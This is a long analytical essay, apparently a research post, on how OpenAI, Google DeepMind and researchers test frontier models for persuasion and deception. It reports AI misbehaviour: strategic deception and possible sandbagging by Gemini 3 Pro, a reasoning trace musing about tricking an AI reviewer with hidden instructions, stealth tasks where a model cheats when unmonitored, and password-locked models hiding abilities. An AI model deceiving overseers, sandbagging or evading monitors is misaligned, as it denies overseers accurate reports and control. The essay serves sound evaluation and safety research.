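Zvi Mowshowitz had made a similar point about OpenAI's original policy in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. He wrote that no small team can draw out of a model everything that people on the internet eventually will, so a company has to allow for that when it sets its thresholds.

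The commenter is right that no test before release can find a model's maximum capability. But fine-tuning would still help a developer judge how large a safety margin to leave, so Adler's proposal is useful even though it can't produce the "most capable version" in his title.

### The policy of April 2025

OpenAI published its revised policy on 15 April. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In the new policy, fine-tuning to bring out a model's abilities appears only as an example of what OpenAI would do before releasing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run or retrain it.

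OpenAI lists twelve key changes at the end of the policy. It says that it is giving safety drills a lower priority, but it doesn't mention that it weakened its promise on fine-tuning. In the relevant entry, it says that the policy now gives "more detail" on elicitation. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, Adler thought it was better to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off. The list supports his criticism, because a reader who hadn't compared the two versions would have thought that OpenAI had strengthened its commitment.

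OpenAI was more open about dropping persuasion. It said it would deal with the risk by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, instructing its models not to manipulate political views, and investigating misuse. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole, such as ways of showing where content came from.

OpenAI gave a thin explanation for removing persuasion. Under the new policy, it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm and wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria. But that definition had barely changed since 2023. The level of economic damage was the same, and severe harm to "many individuals" had become severe harm to thousands. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI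 had described the highest level of persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which sounds severe under either definition.

OpenAI could have made a better case using the other criteria. Propaganda is not new, its effects usually build up slowly, and people can often be talked out of a false belief. Persuasion is also hard to measure, as the contradictory results from the two games show. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk was more amorphous than weapons or hacking and difficult to test before release.

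Other experts in the same article were more critical. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution objected that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to some people, such as children or those who know little about AI. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models seemed to be approaching it. These critics objected to OpenAI no longer tracking the risk, but they did not discuss how well it had elicited persuasion from its models while it was still tracking it.

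The strongest objection came from Mowshowitz, who noted that persuasion was not even one of the new research categories. OpenAI created these categories for capabilities that may contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria, including ones it can't yet measure rigorously. Nuclear and radiological weapons are included, although OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. If persuasion was too hard to measure, it should have been included too.

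OpenAI's new framework still covers some persuasion and deception under other headings. One research category, for models that carry out long series of actions on their own, includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another covers sandbagging, which OpenAI says it could either overcome or account for with "a conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. That bound is close to the safety buffer AI Lab Watch wanted for all tests. AI Lab Watch had supported dropping persuasion but was harsher about deception. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it called the new policy "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", meaning dangers from models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

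OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium grades, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its work. So the Medium ratings for o1, deep research and GPT-4.5 had mattered only because they were not High. Once OpenAI's policy had no High level for persuasion, it no longer required the company to rule one out.

### Fine-tuning for biology and hacking

In August 2025, OpenAI carried out the kind of test Adler wanted when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The system card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, reports that the company fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, once for biology and chemistry and once for hacking. Even with OpenAI's advanced training methods, the model did not reach the High threshold in either area.

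The accompanying OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), explains why this was necessary. It says earlier evaluations had a key flaw because "they study the released version of the model", while determined attackers may fine-tune an open model to remove refusals or make it more harmful. Six months earlier, OpenAI had tested only the released version of deep research on persuasion and called the result maximum elicitation. Outsiders had no access to deep research's weights, but the paper's reasoning still shows why a lack of refusals is not enough for maximum elicitation, since an attacker can also train a willing model to do the harmful task better.

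OpenAI shared an early draft of the paper with outside reviewers, including METR. At the time, OpenAI tracked three risks, which no longer included persuasion. METR notes in its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) that the experiments covered two of the three.

That omission matters more for gpt-oss than for deep research. OpenAI had justified dropping persuasion by pointing to its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. It can monitor and close accounts on its own service, but it can't see what people do with gpt-oss on their own computers, where they can train it on as many persuasive conversations as they like. Testing a fine-tuned gpt-oss for persuasion would therefore have been especially valuable, and OpenAI had just built most of what it needed to do so.

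In 2026, OpenAI brought persuasion back into its written rules by including risk tiers for harmful manipulation in the governance framework it wrote for regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader set of tests and its varied work with outside testers. The ranking covers risk assessment as a whole, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has tried hard enough to find out how persuasive its models are.

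## Google's Gemini reports: persuasion and deception tests on safety-trained models

Google DeepMind has tested persuasion in live conversation with people since 2024, unlike OpenAI in its tests of o1. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, its researchers had Gemini 1.0 models chat with paid participants in the charity, trust and suspicious-link tests that AI Lab Watch liked. They reported early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

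Testing a model in conversation with a real target is more realistic than rating one Reddit reply, but the result still depends on which version of the model is tested. In March 2025, FAR.AI complained that Google had reported dangerous-capability tests only for safety-trained versions of Gemini 1.5. Refusals could therefore have hidden some of the model's capabilities. Google has since run much larger manipulation tests on Gemini 3 Pro. In describing them, it mentions changing the model's instructions but doesn't mention a helpful-only version.

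### FAR.AI's complaint about Gemini 1.5

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test both the version they release and a "helpful-only" version, which refuses nothing. Testing the helpful-only version gives an idea of the harm someone could do after getting past the safeguards with a cleverly worded prompt, by fine-tuning the model or by stealing its weights. Testing the released version shows whether the safeguards work.

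For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only the second kind of test. Google said the model refused more often than earlier ones but did not say how often. Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro without restrictions on the training data. According to Bowen and colleagues, this made removing the safeguards "trivial". A customer could produce a more compliant model than any Google had reported testing.

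Bowen and colleagues discuss a possible defence of Google's approach. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities or because it reliably refuses to use them, and one sound argument may be enough. They interpret Google as relying on refusals. They reply that testing a model both before and after safety training also helps a developer prepare for stronger models. A simpler objection is that Google can't rely on refusals to show that a model is safe if customers can train them away.

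Helpful-only models also have drawbacks. Developers often teach a model to be useful and to refuse in the same stage of training, so they may have to build a helpful-only version specially, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can deal with that risk, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both accepted by then.

The complaint is a fair criticism of Google's reporting, but it doesn't show that Gemini 1.5 was more persuasive than Google thought. Bowen and colleagues include "advanced persuasion techniques" in their definition of harmful capabilities, but spend most of the paper on weapons and hacking. They say their proposal is about misuse and doesn't address models that deceive or scheme on their own. Their argument extends easily to persuasion but less easily to deception, because refusing a user's request and choosing not to deceive a supervisor are different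 behaviours.

### A case study in chemistry

Bowen and colleagues also ran their own tests on four commercial models. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they needed a test that safety-trained models would not refuse. They used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, which measures knowledge useful for chemical weapons but is harmless enough to get past most safeguards. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

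| Model | Correct multiple-choice answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a later summary, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) show how a developer might use such results by setting limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they describe as arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeds both. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose documentation they criticised, falls below both, and they suggest that it might be safe even with broader access. All four models would stay within a knowledge limit of 80%.

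The case study contains no persuasion test, but it helps show when the choice between a safety-trained and a helpful-only model matters. In a separate experiment with Meta's open Llama 3 models, Bowen and colleagues found that helpful-only fine-tuning greatly reduced refusals without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. If a safety-trained model answers all the questions anyway, a tester loses little by using it.

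Persuasion is harder to handle this way. A model can answer a multiple-choice question or refuse it, but in a conversation it can also comply only partly. It might mention the other side's best argument, soften its claims or stop pressing when the other person hesitates. Any of these could make the model less persuasive without counting as a refusal.

### "Low-refusal" and "without guardrails"

FAR.AI's comparison of companies is the more useful part of its work for anyone reading a system card. Bowen and colleagues found that companies sometimes reported full results, sometimes used terms without defining them, and sometimes reported nothing.

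| Model | What the developer disclosed | What readers could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Results for helpful-only and safety-trained versions, with details of the weapons tests | How far stronger elicitation would have raised the scores |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed set thresholds | How often that version refused, and how well the released model's safeguards worked |
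| Google's Gemini 1.5 | Results for safety-trained versions | How often the model refused, and how it would have scored otherwise |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons tests, plus hacking tests "without guardrails" | Which version took the weapons tests |
| Alibaba's Qwen-2 | Compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy | Whether it had dangerous capabilities |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No safety tests | Almost anything about its safety |

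Anthropic's "low-refusal" model was better than nothing, since it at least tried to remove the problem. But the word "low" covers a wide range. Suppose such a model persuades 27% of the people it talks to, and that every failure caused by a refusal counts as a failure to persuade. If the conversations it refuses would have gone about as well as the rest, its success rate without refusals is

observed success rate / (1 − refusal rate)

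With a refusal rate of 10%, that comes to 0.27 / 0.9 = 30%. With a rate of 40%, it is 0.27 / 0.6 = 45%. If a company set its threshold at 40%, the first result would be below it and the second above it, yet both models could be called "low-refusal" if nobody defines the term.

Meta's tests show that this matters in practice. Bowen and colleagues point out that the models in Meta's hacking tests kept refusing even though Meta described the tests as "without guardrails". They propose, as a minimum standard, that a model count as pre-mitigation only if it complies with every request it is capable of fulfilling.

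The safety-trained version of OpenAI's o1-preview did better with human judges than the version without safety training, so FAR.AI's request for results from both versions makes sense for persuasion as well as for weapons.

Outside evaluators could do little to fill the gaps. Bowen and colleagues found that METR and the British government's AI institute had also mostly tested safety-trained models, perhaps because companies gave them access to no others.

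### A new threshold for manipulation

Google's reporting got worse before it got better. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to governments. A spokesperson replied that the model had gone through "pre-release testing". That may well have been true, but without a card nobody outside Google could judge how good the testing was.

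On 22 September Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets its thresholds. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described this as a new category for models that might become persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. The update came five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, and a few weeks after the EU's Code of Practice, which covers the same risk, began to apply to new models.

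Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines a threshold that a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change. The company also has a lower "alert threshold", meant to give it warning before a model reaches the main one.

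Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below both. It recruited 610 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and tested them in four steps:

1. Each participant gave a number for the strength and direction of their opinion on a topic.
2. Some then chatted with a model. Google had instructed it to argue for a particular position and given it a list of manipulative techniques that it could use if it wanted. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against.
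3. Participants gave their opinion again.
4. Google asked whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both outperformed the flashcards on most measures, and Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google saw no sign that this made it more effective.

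### What the Gemini 3 test could rule out

Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development and published manipulation results for the final one. The model used manipulative techniques when Google prompted it to. Two of the usual complaints, that the developer tested an outdated snapshot and that the model refused to take part, are therefore weak here.

Google's elicitation was still limited. The report describes a prompt and a list of techniques, but no fine-tuning, no helpful-only version, no drafting of several replies and no tools. Google's hacking tests in the same report were far more thorough. They let Gemini 3 Pro attempt each challenge 75 times, added web search and other tools, and used a scaffold that made the model review its plan before every action. Google accepted that these changes made comparisons with older models less exact because it cared more about measuring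 the newest model accurately. That is the right priority, and the manipulation tests would have benefited from it too.

"No significant difference" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Google reports 421 participants in the chatbot condition. If it divided them evenly between the two models, each talked to about 210 people. If about half of them changed their minds, the standard error of the difference between the models is

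√(0.5 × 0.5 / 210 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 210) ≈ 0.049

A gap would have to be almost 10 percentage points to count as statistically significant, so the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real improvement of 10 points. It could have detected a large gain in manipulative skill but might easily have missed a moderate one.

Whether a moderate gain would matter depends on how far the model was from the alert threshold. Google writes that the results "did not near" the threshold but gives no number for it in its account of the test. Google also says that its decisions include a safety margin for the limits of its evaluations, which is the buffer AI Lab Watch wanted from OpenAI. It gives no number for the margin either, so outsiders can't check it.

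Google also had outside testers send Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Few of the answers were overtly harmful. This is useful evidence about what the model will write, but a model that rarely produces extremist material could still be very good at persuading someone to hand over their savings.

### Ten thousand participants

In March 2026, Google published a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation, so any weakness in their design may also affect later decisions to rule out dangerous manipulation.

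Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read one-sided flip cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five turns. In one version of the chat, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, it had the same kind of goal but wasn't given any such techniques, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Akbulut and colleagues measured whether people's beliefs had strengthened or reversed, whether they would take a step such as signing a petition, and whether they would risk or give up some of their bonus payment.

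The results depended heavily on the subject:

- **Public policy:** both versions of the chat beat the cards on every measure except giving money. Neither version was significantly better than the other.
- **Investments:** both versions beat the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to stake money. Instructions to manipulate helped only with strengthening beliefs.
- **Health:** without those instructions, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. With them, it reversed more people's beliefs than either the cards or the milder version did.

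In the policy chats, an AI judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it was not. The extra manipulation made no significant difference to the outcome. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less success, although Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons.

This finding casts doubt on how Google tried to bring out the model's persuasive ability in the Gemini 3 report, which was to offer it manipulative techniques. If those techniques add little, the prompt probably did not make Gemini as persuasive as it could have been. Akbulut and colleagues themselves cite large experiments in which factual detail contributed more to persuasion than personalisation or model size. A prompt that asked for relevant facts might have been a harder test.

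Among results from actual persuasion tests, the health results come closest to supporting FAR.AI's complaint. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety guardrails on health topics may have made it follow its instructions more closely and become less engaging. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. If this is right, safety training lowered the score without causing any refusals, so counting refusals would not have revealed the problem.

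Another explanation is that the health cards were unusually good. Google presented them as reviews from focus groups, and they worked better than the cards on the other subjects. The results would look much the same whether the model was weak or the cards were strong. Google could separate the two explanations by rerunning the health conversations with a helpful-only Gemini and the same cards. In the paper's main text, Akbulut and colleagues mention neither a helpful-only version nor fine-tuning, and their remark about guardrails suggests that they used a safety-trained model.

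The larger study also shows a gap in the evidence for the November rule-out. Google had ruled out manipulation in "high stakes contexts" generally, but all of the participants whose results it published then were in the UK. The measures, a petition and a donation, match the public policy part of the larger study, so Google had apparently tested only one kind of subject. In the larger study, Gemini was most effective on investments, and results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

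Google deserves credit for publishing the results that make this criticism possible. Akbulut and colleagues also list what they did not test, including voice and video, highly personalised manipulation, romantic or companion chatbots, and people using the model to write propaganda. The last omission is large because a propagandist's target may never talk to Gemini. Outside reviewers have published little or nothing on the elicitation in either study.

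### Deception and the stealth tests

Google treats a model's ability to deceive its overseers as a separate risk. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on four stealth challenges, in which the model must pursue a secret aim without raising suspicion, and eleven challenges that test whether it understands its own situation. In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can close tickets faster by breaking the rules. An automatic checker reviews its work from time to time, so the model does best if it works out when cheating is likely to go unnoticed.

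Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts and a scaffold that let it reason and reflect. The model solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the eleven on situational awareness. Google argues that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of top humans to cause severe harm by sabotage, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro fell short.

That conclusion is important to Google's assessment of the risk from deception. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts agreed that users might occasionally encounter such deception, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth.

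Elicitation was better in the stealth tests than in the manipulation tests, but the results still call for caution. Google ran the stealth tests on a "similar earlier version" of the model and argued that general capability tests showed no material change in the final version. OpenAI defended its o1 results in a similar way. Gemini 3 Pro also did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models on one of the stealth challenges. It may really be weaker at the task, or the scaffold may suit it less well.

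A third possibility is that the model was sandbagging, or deliberately failing the tests. Google looked for sandbagging and found no examples, although in several transcripts the model identified its environment as artificial. In one, its reasoning raised the possibility that the reviewer was another AI that it could trick with hidden instructions. Google's checks, helped by the model's readable reasoning, make sandbagging less likely, but Google does not describe any fine-tuning to remove sandbagging that the checks might have missed.

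### Gemini 4

Google's position on deception had changed by the time it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In the safety report's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" its levels for stealth and situational awareness, hacking, and biological weapons. The list omits harmful manipulation, which implies that Google still considered Argon clear of that threshold.

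Google had revised its framework in April. The contents page of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse and stealth under a "Tracked Capability Level", a category separate from the critical levels. According to frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was the only version Google published without a press release.

Mowshowitz welcomed the Argon report's 217-page length but found the report frustrating. He often had "no way to tell" what the scores meant, and he accused Google of choosing whichever older model made Argon look better in a given comparison, most clearly for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. These complaints concern reporting in general, not the manipulation tests. He also noted that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, with mixed evidence on whether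 this affects its behaviour. Recognising tests more often makes any low deception score harder to trust.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation, and its summary refers to an "unmitigated model", which is a step towards what FAR.AI wanted. But "unmitigated" alone could describe either a helpful-only model or a safety-trained one with its outer filters switched off. The safety-trained model would still have any reluctance it learned in training, and such reluctance may have weakened Gemini 3 Pro's health conversations.

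The same uncertainty applies to Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google announced later that month. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google said that the external hacking evaluations took place "without guardrails". Meta had used the same phrase for models that continued to refuse requests.

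## Experiments that trained models to persuade or to deceive

Critics who accuse a developer of under-elicitation assume that more effort would have raised the model's score, perhaps by enough to change the rating. Several groups of researchers have measured how much extra effort helps. For persuasion, a good prompt helped more than fine-tuning the model did. Fine-tuning is more useful when a model is hiding an ability, a concern mainly in tests of deception. None of these researchers set out to assess a developer's system card, so their results are only indirect evidence about the published rule-outs.

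### An experiment with 77,000 people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. The models ranged from a tiny open one to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and between them they argued for 707 political positions. Each test had four steps:

1. A participant rated a position from 0 to 100, for example that the UK should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.
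2. The participant chatted with a model that had instructions to argue for the position. The average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
3. The participant rated the position again.
4. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The difference, in percentage points, is the model's effect.

The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can". In others, they instructed the model to lead with facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, or listen at length before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing.

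They also tried two kinds of training. In the first, ordinary fine-tuning, they trained two of Meta's open Llama models further on 9,270 conversations that had shifted participants' opinions more than their starting views and backgrounds would predict.

For the second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to act as a judge, predicting how far a participant's opinion would move. During a live chat, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies to each message, and the judge picked the one it predicted would work best. Hackenburg and colleagues count this as training for persuasion, but it leaves the persuading model unchanged, so it is closer to a scaffold that allows several attempts and has a well-trained selector.

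### Fine-tuning the persuader did little

The supplement to the published paper by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the effect of each model with and without training, in percentage points:

| Model | Prompts only | Fine-tuned | Trained judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (small) | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (large) | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.62 | – | 8.89 | – |
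| Grok 3 | 9.05 | – | 9.66 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | – | 11.78 | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | – | 12.74 | – |

With prompts alone, the small Llama moved opinions by 5.93 points. With the judge choosing its replies, it moved them by 8.97:

8.97 − 5.93 = 3.04 points, or 51% more

That was the best case. Across both Llamas the judge added 2.32 points, while fine-tuning added 0.26, which could easily be chance.

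The judge helped the commercial models much less. It added nothing in the second of the three studies and 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average was 0.63 points, about 6% of what those models achieved without it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which leaves the judge less to choose from. In the rough calculation for o1, keeping the best of 16 drafts raised its percentile from 85 to somewhere between 91 and 96. Given these results, 91 looks more realistic than 96, and even 91 may be too high.

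Some public summaries make fine-tuning sound more powerful than it was. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg says that "very small, widely-available models can be fine-tuned" to match huge proprietary ones. But fine-tuning alone left the small Llama well below GPT-4o. It matched GPT-4o only with the help of the judge, which was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o. A propagandist copying the method would need a capable judge and tens of thousands of conversations with measured results, both of which a large developer could get far more easily.

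The experiment leaves out two kinds of training that critics might reasonably ask for. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o as a judge but never as a persuader, and they didn't reward a persuading model directly each time it changed someone's mind. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment of the second kind, which used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade another Llama model. The trained model improved significantly but remained less persuasive than frontier models. Because it practiced on a model, it may have learned tricks that wouldn't work on people. It is still unknown how much more persuasive a frontier model would become if it were rewarded for changing people's minds.

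### Prompts, versions and conversations

Several other choices mattered more than fine-tuning:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |
| Trained judge, Llama models | 2.32 |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence instead of the plain one | 2.29 |
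| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| Trained judge, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama models | 0.26 |

The facts prompt raised the average effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, a gain of 27%. Deep canvassing did 1.53 points worse than the plain request, so the best and worst prompts were 3.82 points apart, more than the judge added to the small Llama. The strongest models gained most from the facts prompt. In the last study, averaged over versions with and without the judge, GPT-4.5 had an effect of 15.51 points with the facts prompt and 10.49 with the other seven prompts.

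A critic of a persuasion test should therefore ask first which prompts the developer tried and whether it reported the result from the best one. This strengthens the doubts about how OpenAI averaged over strategies for o1 and about Google's list of manipulative techniques for Gemini 3 Pro.

The result for GPT-4o supports the complaint about testing earlier snapshots. The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, and the researchers did nothing to make the newer one more persuasive. OpenAI's own further training had raised its persuasive effect by more than the judge did for any commercial model. OpenAI defended its testing of o1 partly on the grounds that the base model hadn't changed, which therefore looks like weak reassurance. But the two GPT-4o versions were seven months apart, so the comparison doesn't show that a few weeks of late changes made o1 more persuasive.

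The advantage of conversation also matters for o1, because its tests with human judges used only short texts. A developer who prompts a model well can still underestimate how persuasive it is by letting it send only one message.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt and training. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, without giving it the outcomes of those conversations. The average effect in the selected conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition, and it was 26.1 points among participants who were initially opposed. These are large shifts for a short chat, though about 60% of GPT-4o's effect had faded a month later.

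### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to produce more false claims. The researchers extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of them as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers.

| Model in the last study | Accurate claims, facts prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
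|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-4.5 | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62% | 78% |
| Grok 3 | 45% | 73% |

For the Llama models, the judge reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning raised it by 4.9 points without making the models significantly more persuasive.

A false claim isn't necessarily a lie. AISI, the British government institute where several of the researchers work, suggests that models asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones. When the researchers told the large Llama to use fabricated information, it made somewhat more false claims but was no more persuasive.

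This weakens one possible objection to testing a safety-trained model. Honesty training that stops a model from making things up probably doesn't hide much of its persuasive ability, though refusals and hedging still can.

### Prompted models against champion debaters

OpenAI ruled out a High persuasion rating for o1 because it did not outperform top human writers. Newer models outperform top human persuaders in text conversations, even without fine-tuning.

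In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the facts prompt with several commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. No individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

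The advantage came mostly from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters.

The study shows that a test with short answers can hide the main thing that makes these models persuasive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about o1. OpenAI's test compared single replies, and the people who wrote the human ones had as much time as they liked. This study compared averages over many conversations, and a model can beat every debater on average but still lose many individual exchanges.

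The researchers also tested whether people would act on what they heard. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. The effect on political opinions had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

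### Games with hidden roles

There is much less evidence on training models to deceive. Most of it comes from games in which a few players have a secret role and the others try to identify them.

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the game Among Us, where crewmates carry out tasks while hidden impostors try to kill them. Players discuss what they have seen and try to identify the impostors. Among Us is a better setting for studying lies than the party game Mafia because players can compare a statement with what they saw happen.

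Other researchers use Werewolf, in which a few hidden werewolves play against a larger group of villagers. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), a language model proposes statements and actions, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning helps choose among them. The researchers ran 100 games for each pairing of their agent with four rival designs, with five villagers against two werewolves. When playing as the villagers, their agent had the highest win rate against every opponent. Villagers win by catching liars, so this is evidence of skill at detecting deception more than at deceiving.

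*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) goes further by fine-tuning the language model itself, alternating between learning a strategy and training the model to prefer the better moves. The researchers tested the agent on each side in sets of 100 games and credit its strong performance largely to combining these two steps.

These experiments suggest that training can improve a model's play, but they provide little evidence of how far a developer's deception score is from the maximum. The tournaments compare whole designs, so they don't isolate what fine-tuning added to a given model. Winning depends on reasoning and voting as well as lying. Everyone in the game also expects some players to lie, whereas a supervisor at a company may trust the model.

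A more useful experiment would compare how often one model wins as a werewolf against people before and after fine-tuning. The researchers could then give both versions a stealth test like Google's customer-support task. If the fine-tuned version improved only at Werewolf, there would be little reason to think that developers had missed a general skill at deception.

### Abilities that a model hides

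Fine-tuning has worked better when a model already has an ability but doesn't show it. Researchers study this with password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. The Elicitation Game uses such models.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) explains how to build a password-locked model. The researchers trained a model to copy a strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and a weak model's answers when it didn't. Their default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, such as a remark about catching a swordfish while fishing for tuna, so the model had to learn the right phrase rather than respond to any odd sentence.

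*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only a few correct examples undoes such a lock. *The Elicitation Game* showed that prompting can work too, and *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that earlier locks resisted prompting only weakly.

The Elicitation Game also tested steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs instead of retraining it, but steering failed. The two 2026 papers present more precise versions of steering. Reference-grafting finds the internal signals involved in hiding an ability and sets them to the values they have when the model answers honestly. It matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning questions but was less successful with code. The other method targets attention heads, the parts of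 a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. It exposed hidden abilities and had little effect on accuracy when the model was already answering honestly.

These experiments are close to a best case for elicitation because the researchers had hidden the capability themselves and had correct answers to train on. Persuasion has no correct answers to train on, only conversations that seem to have gone well. For deception, a tester could write examples of successful lies, but training on them might teach the model to deceive rather than reveal an ability it already had.

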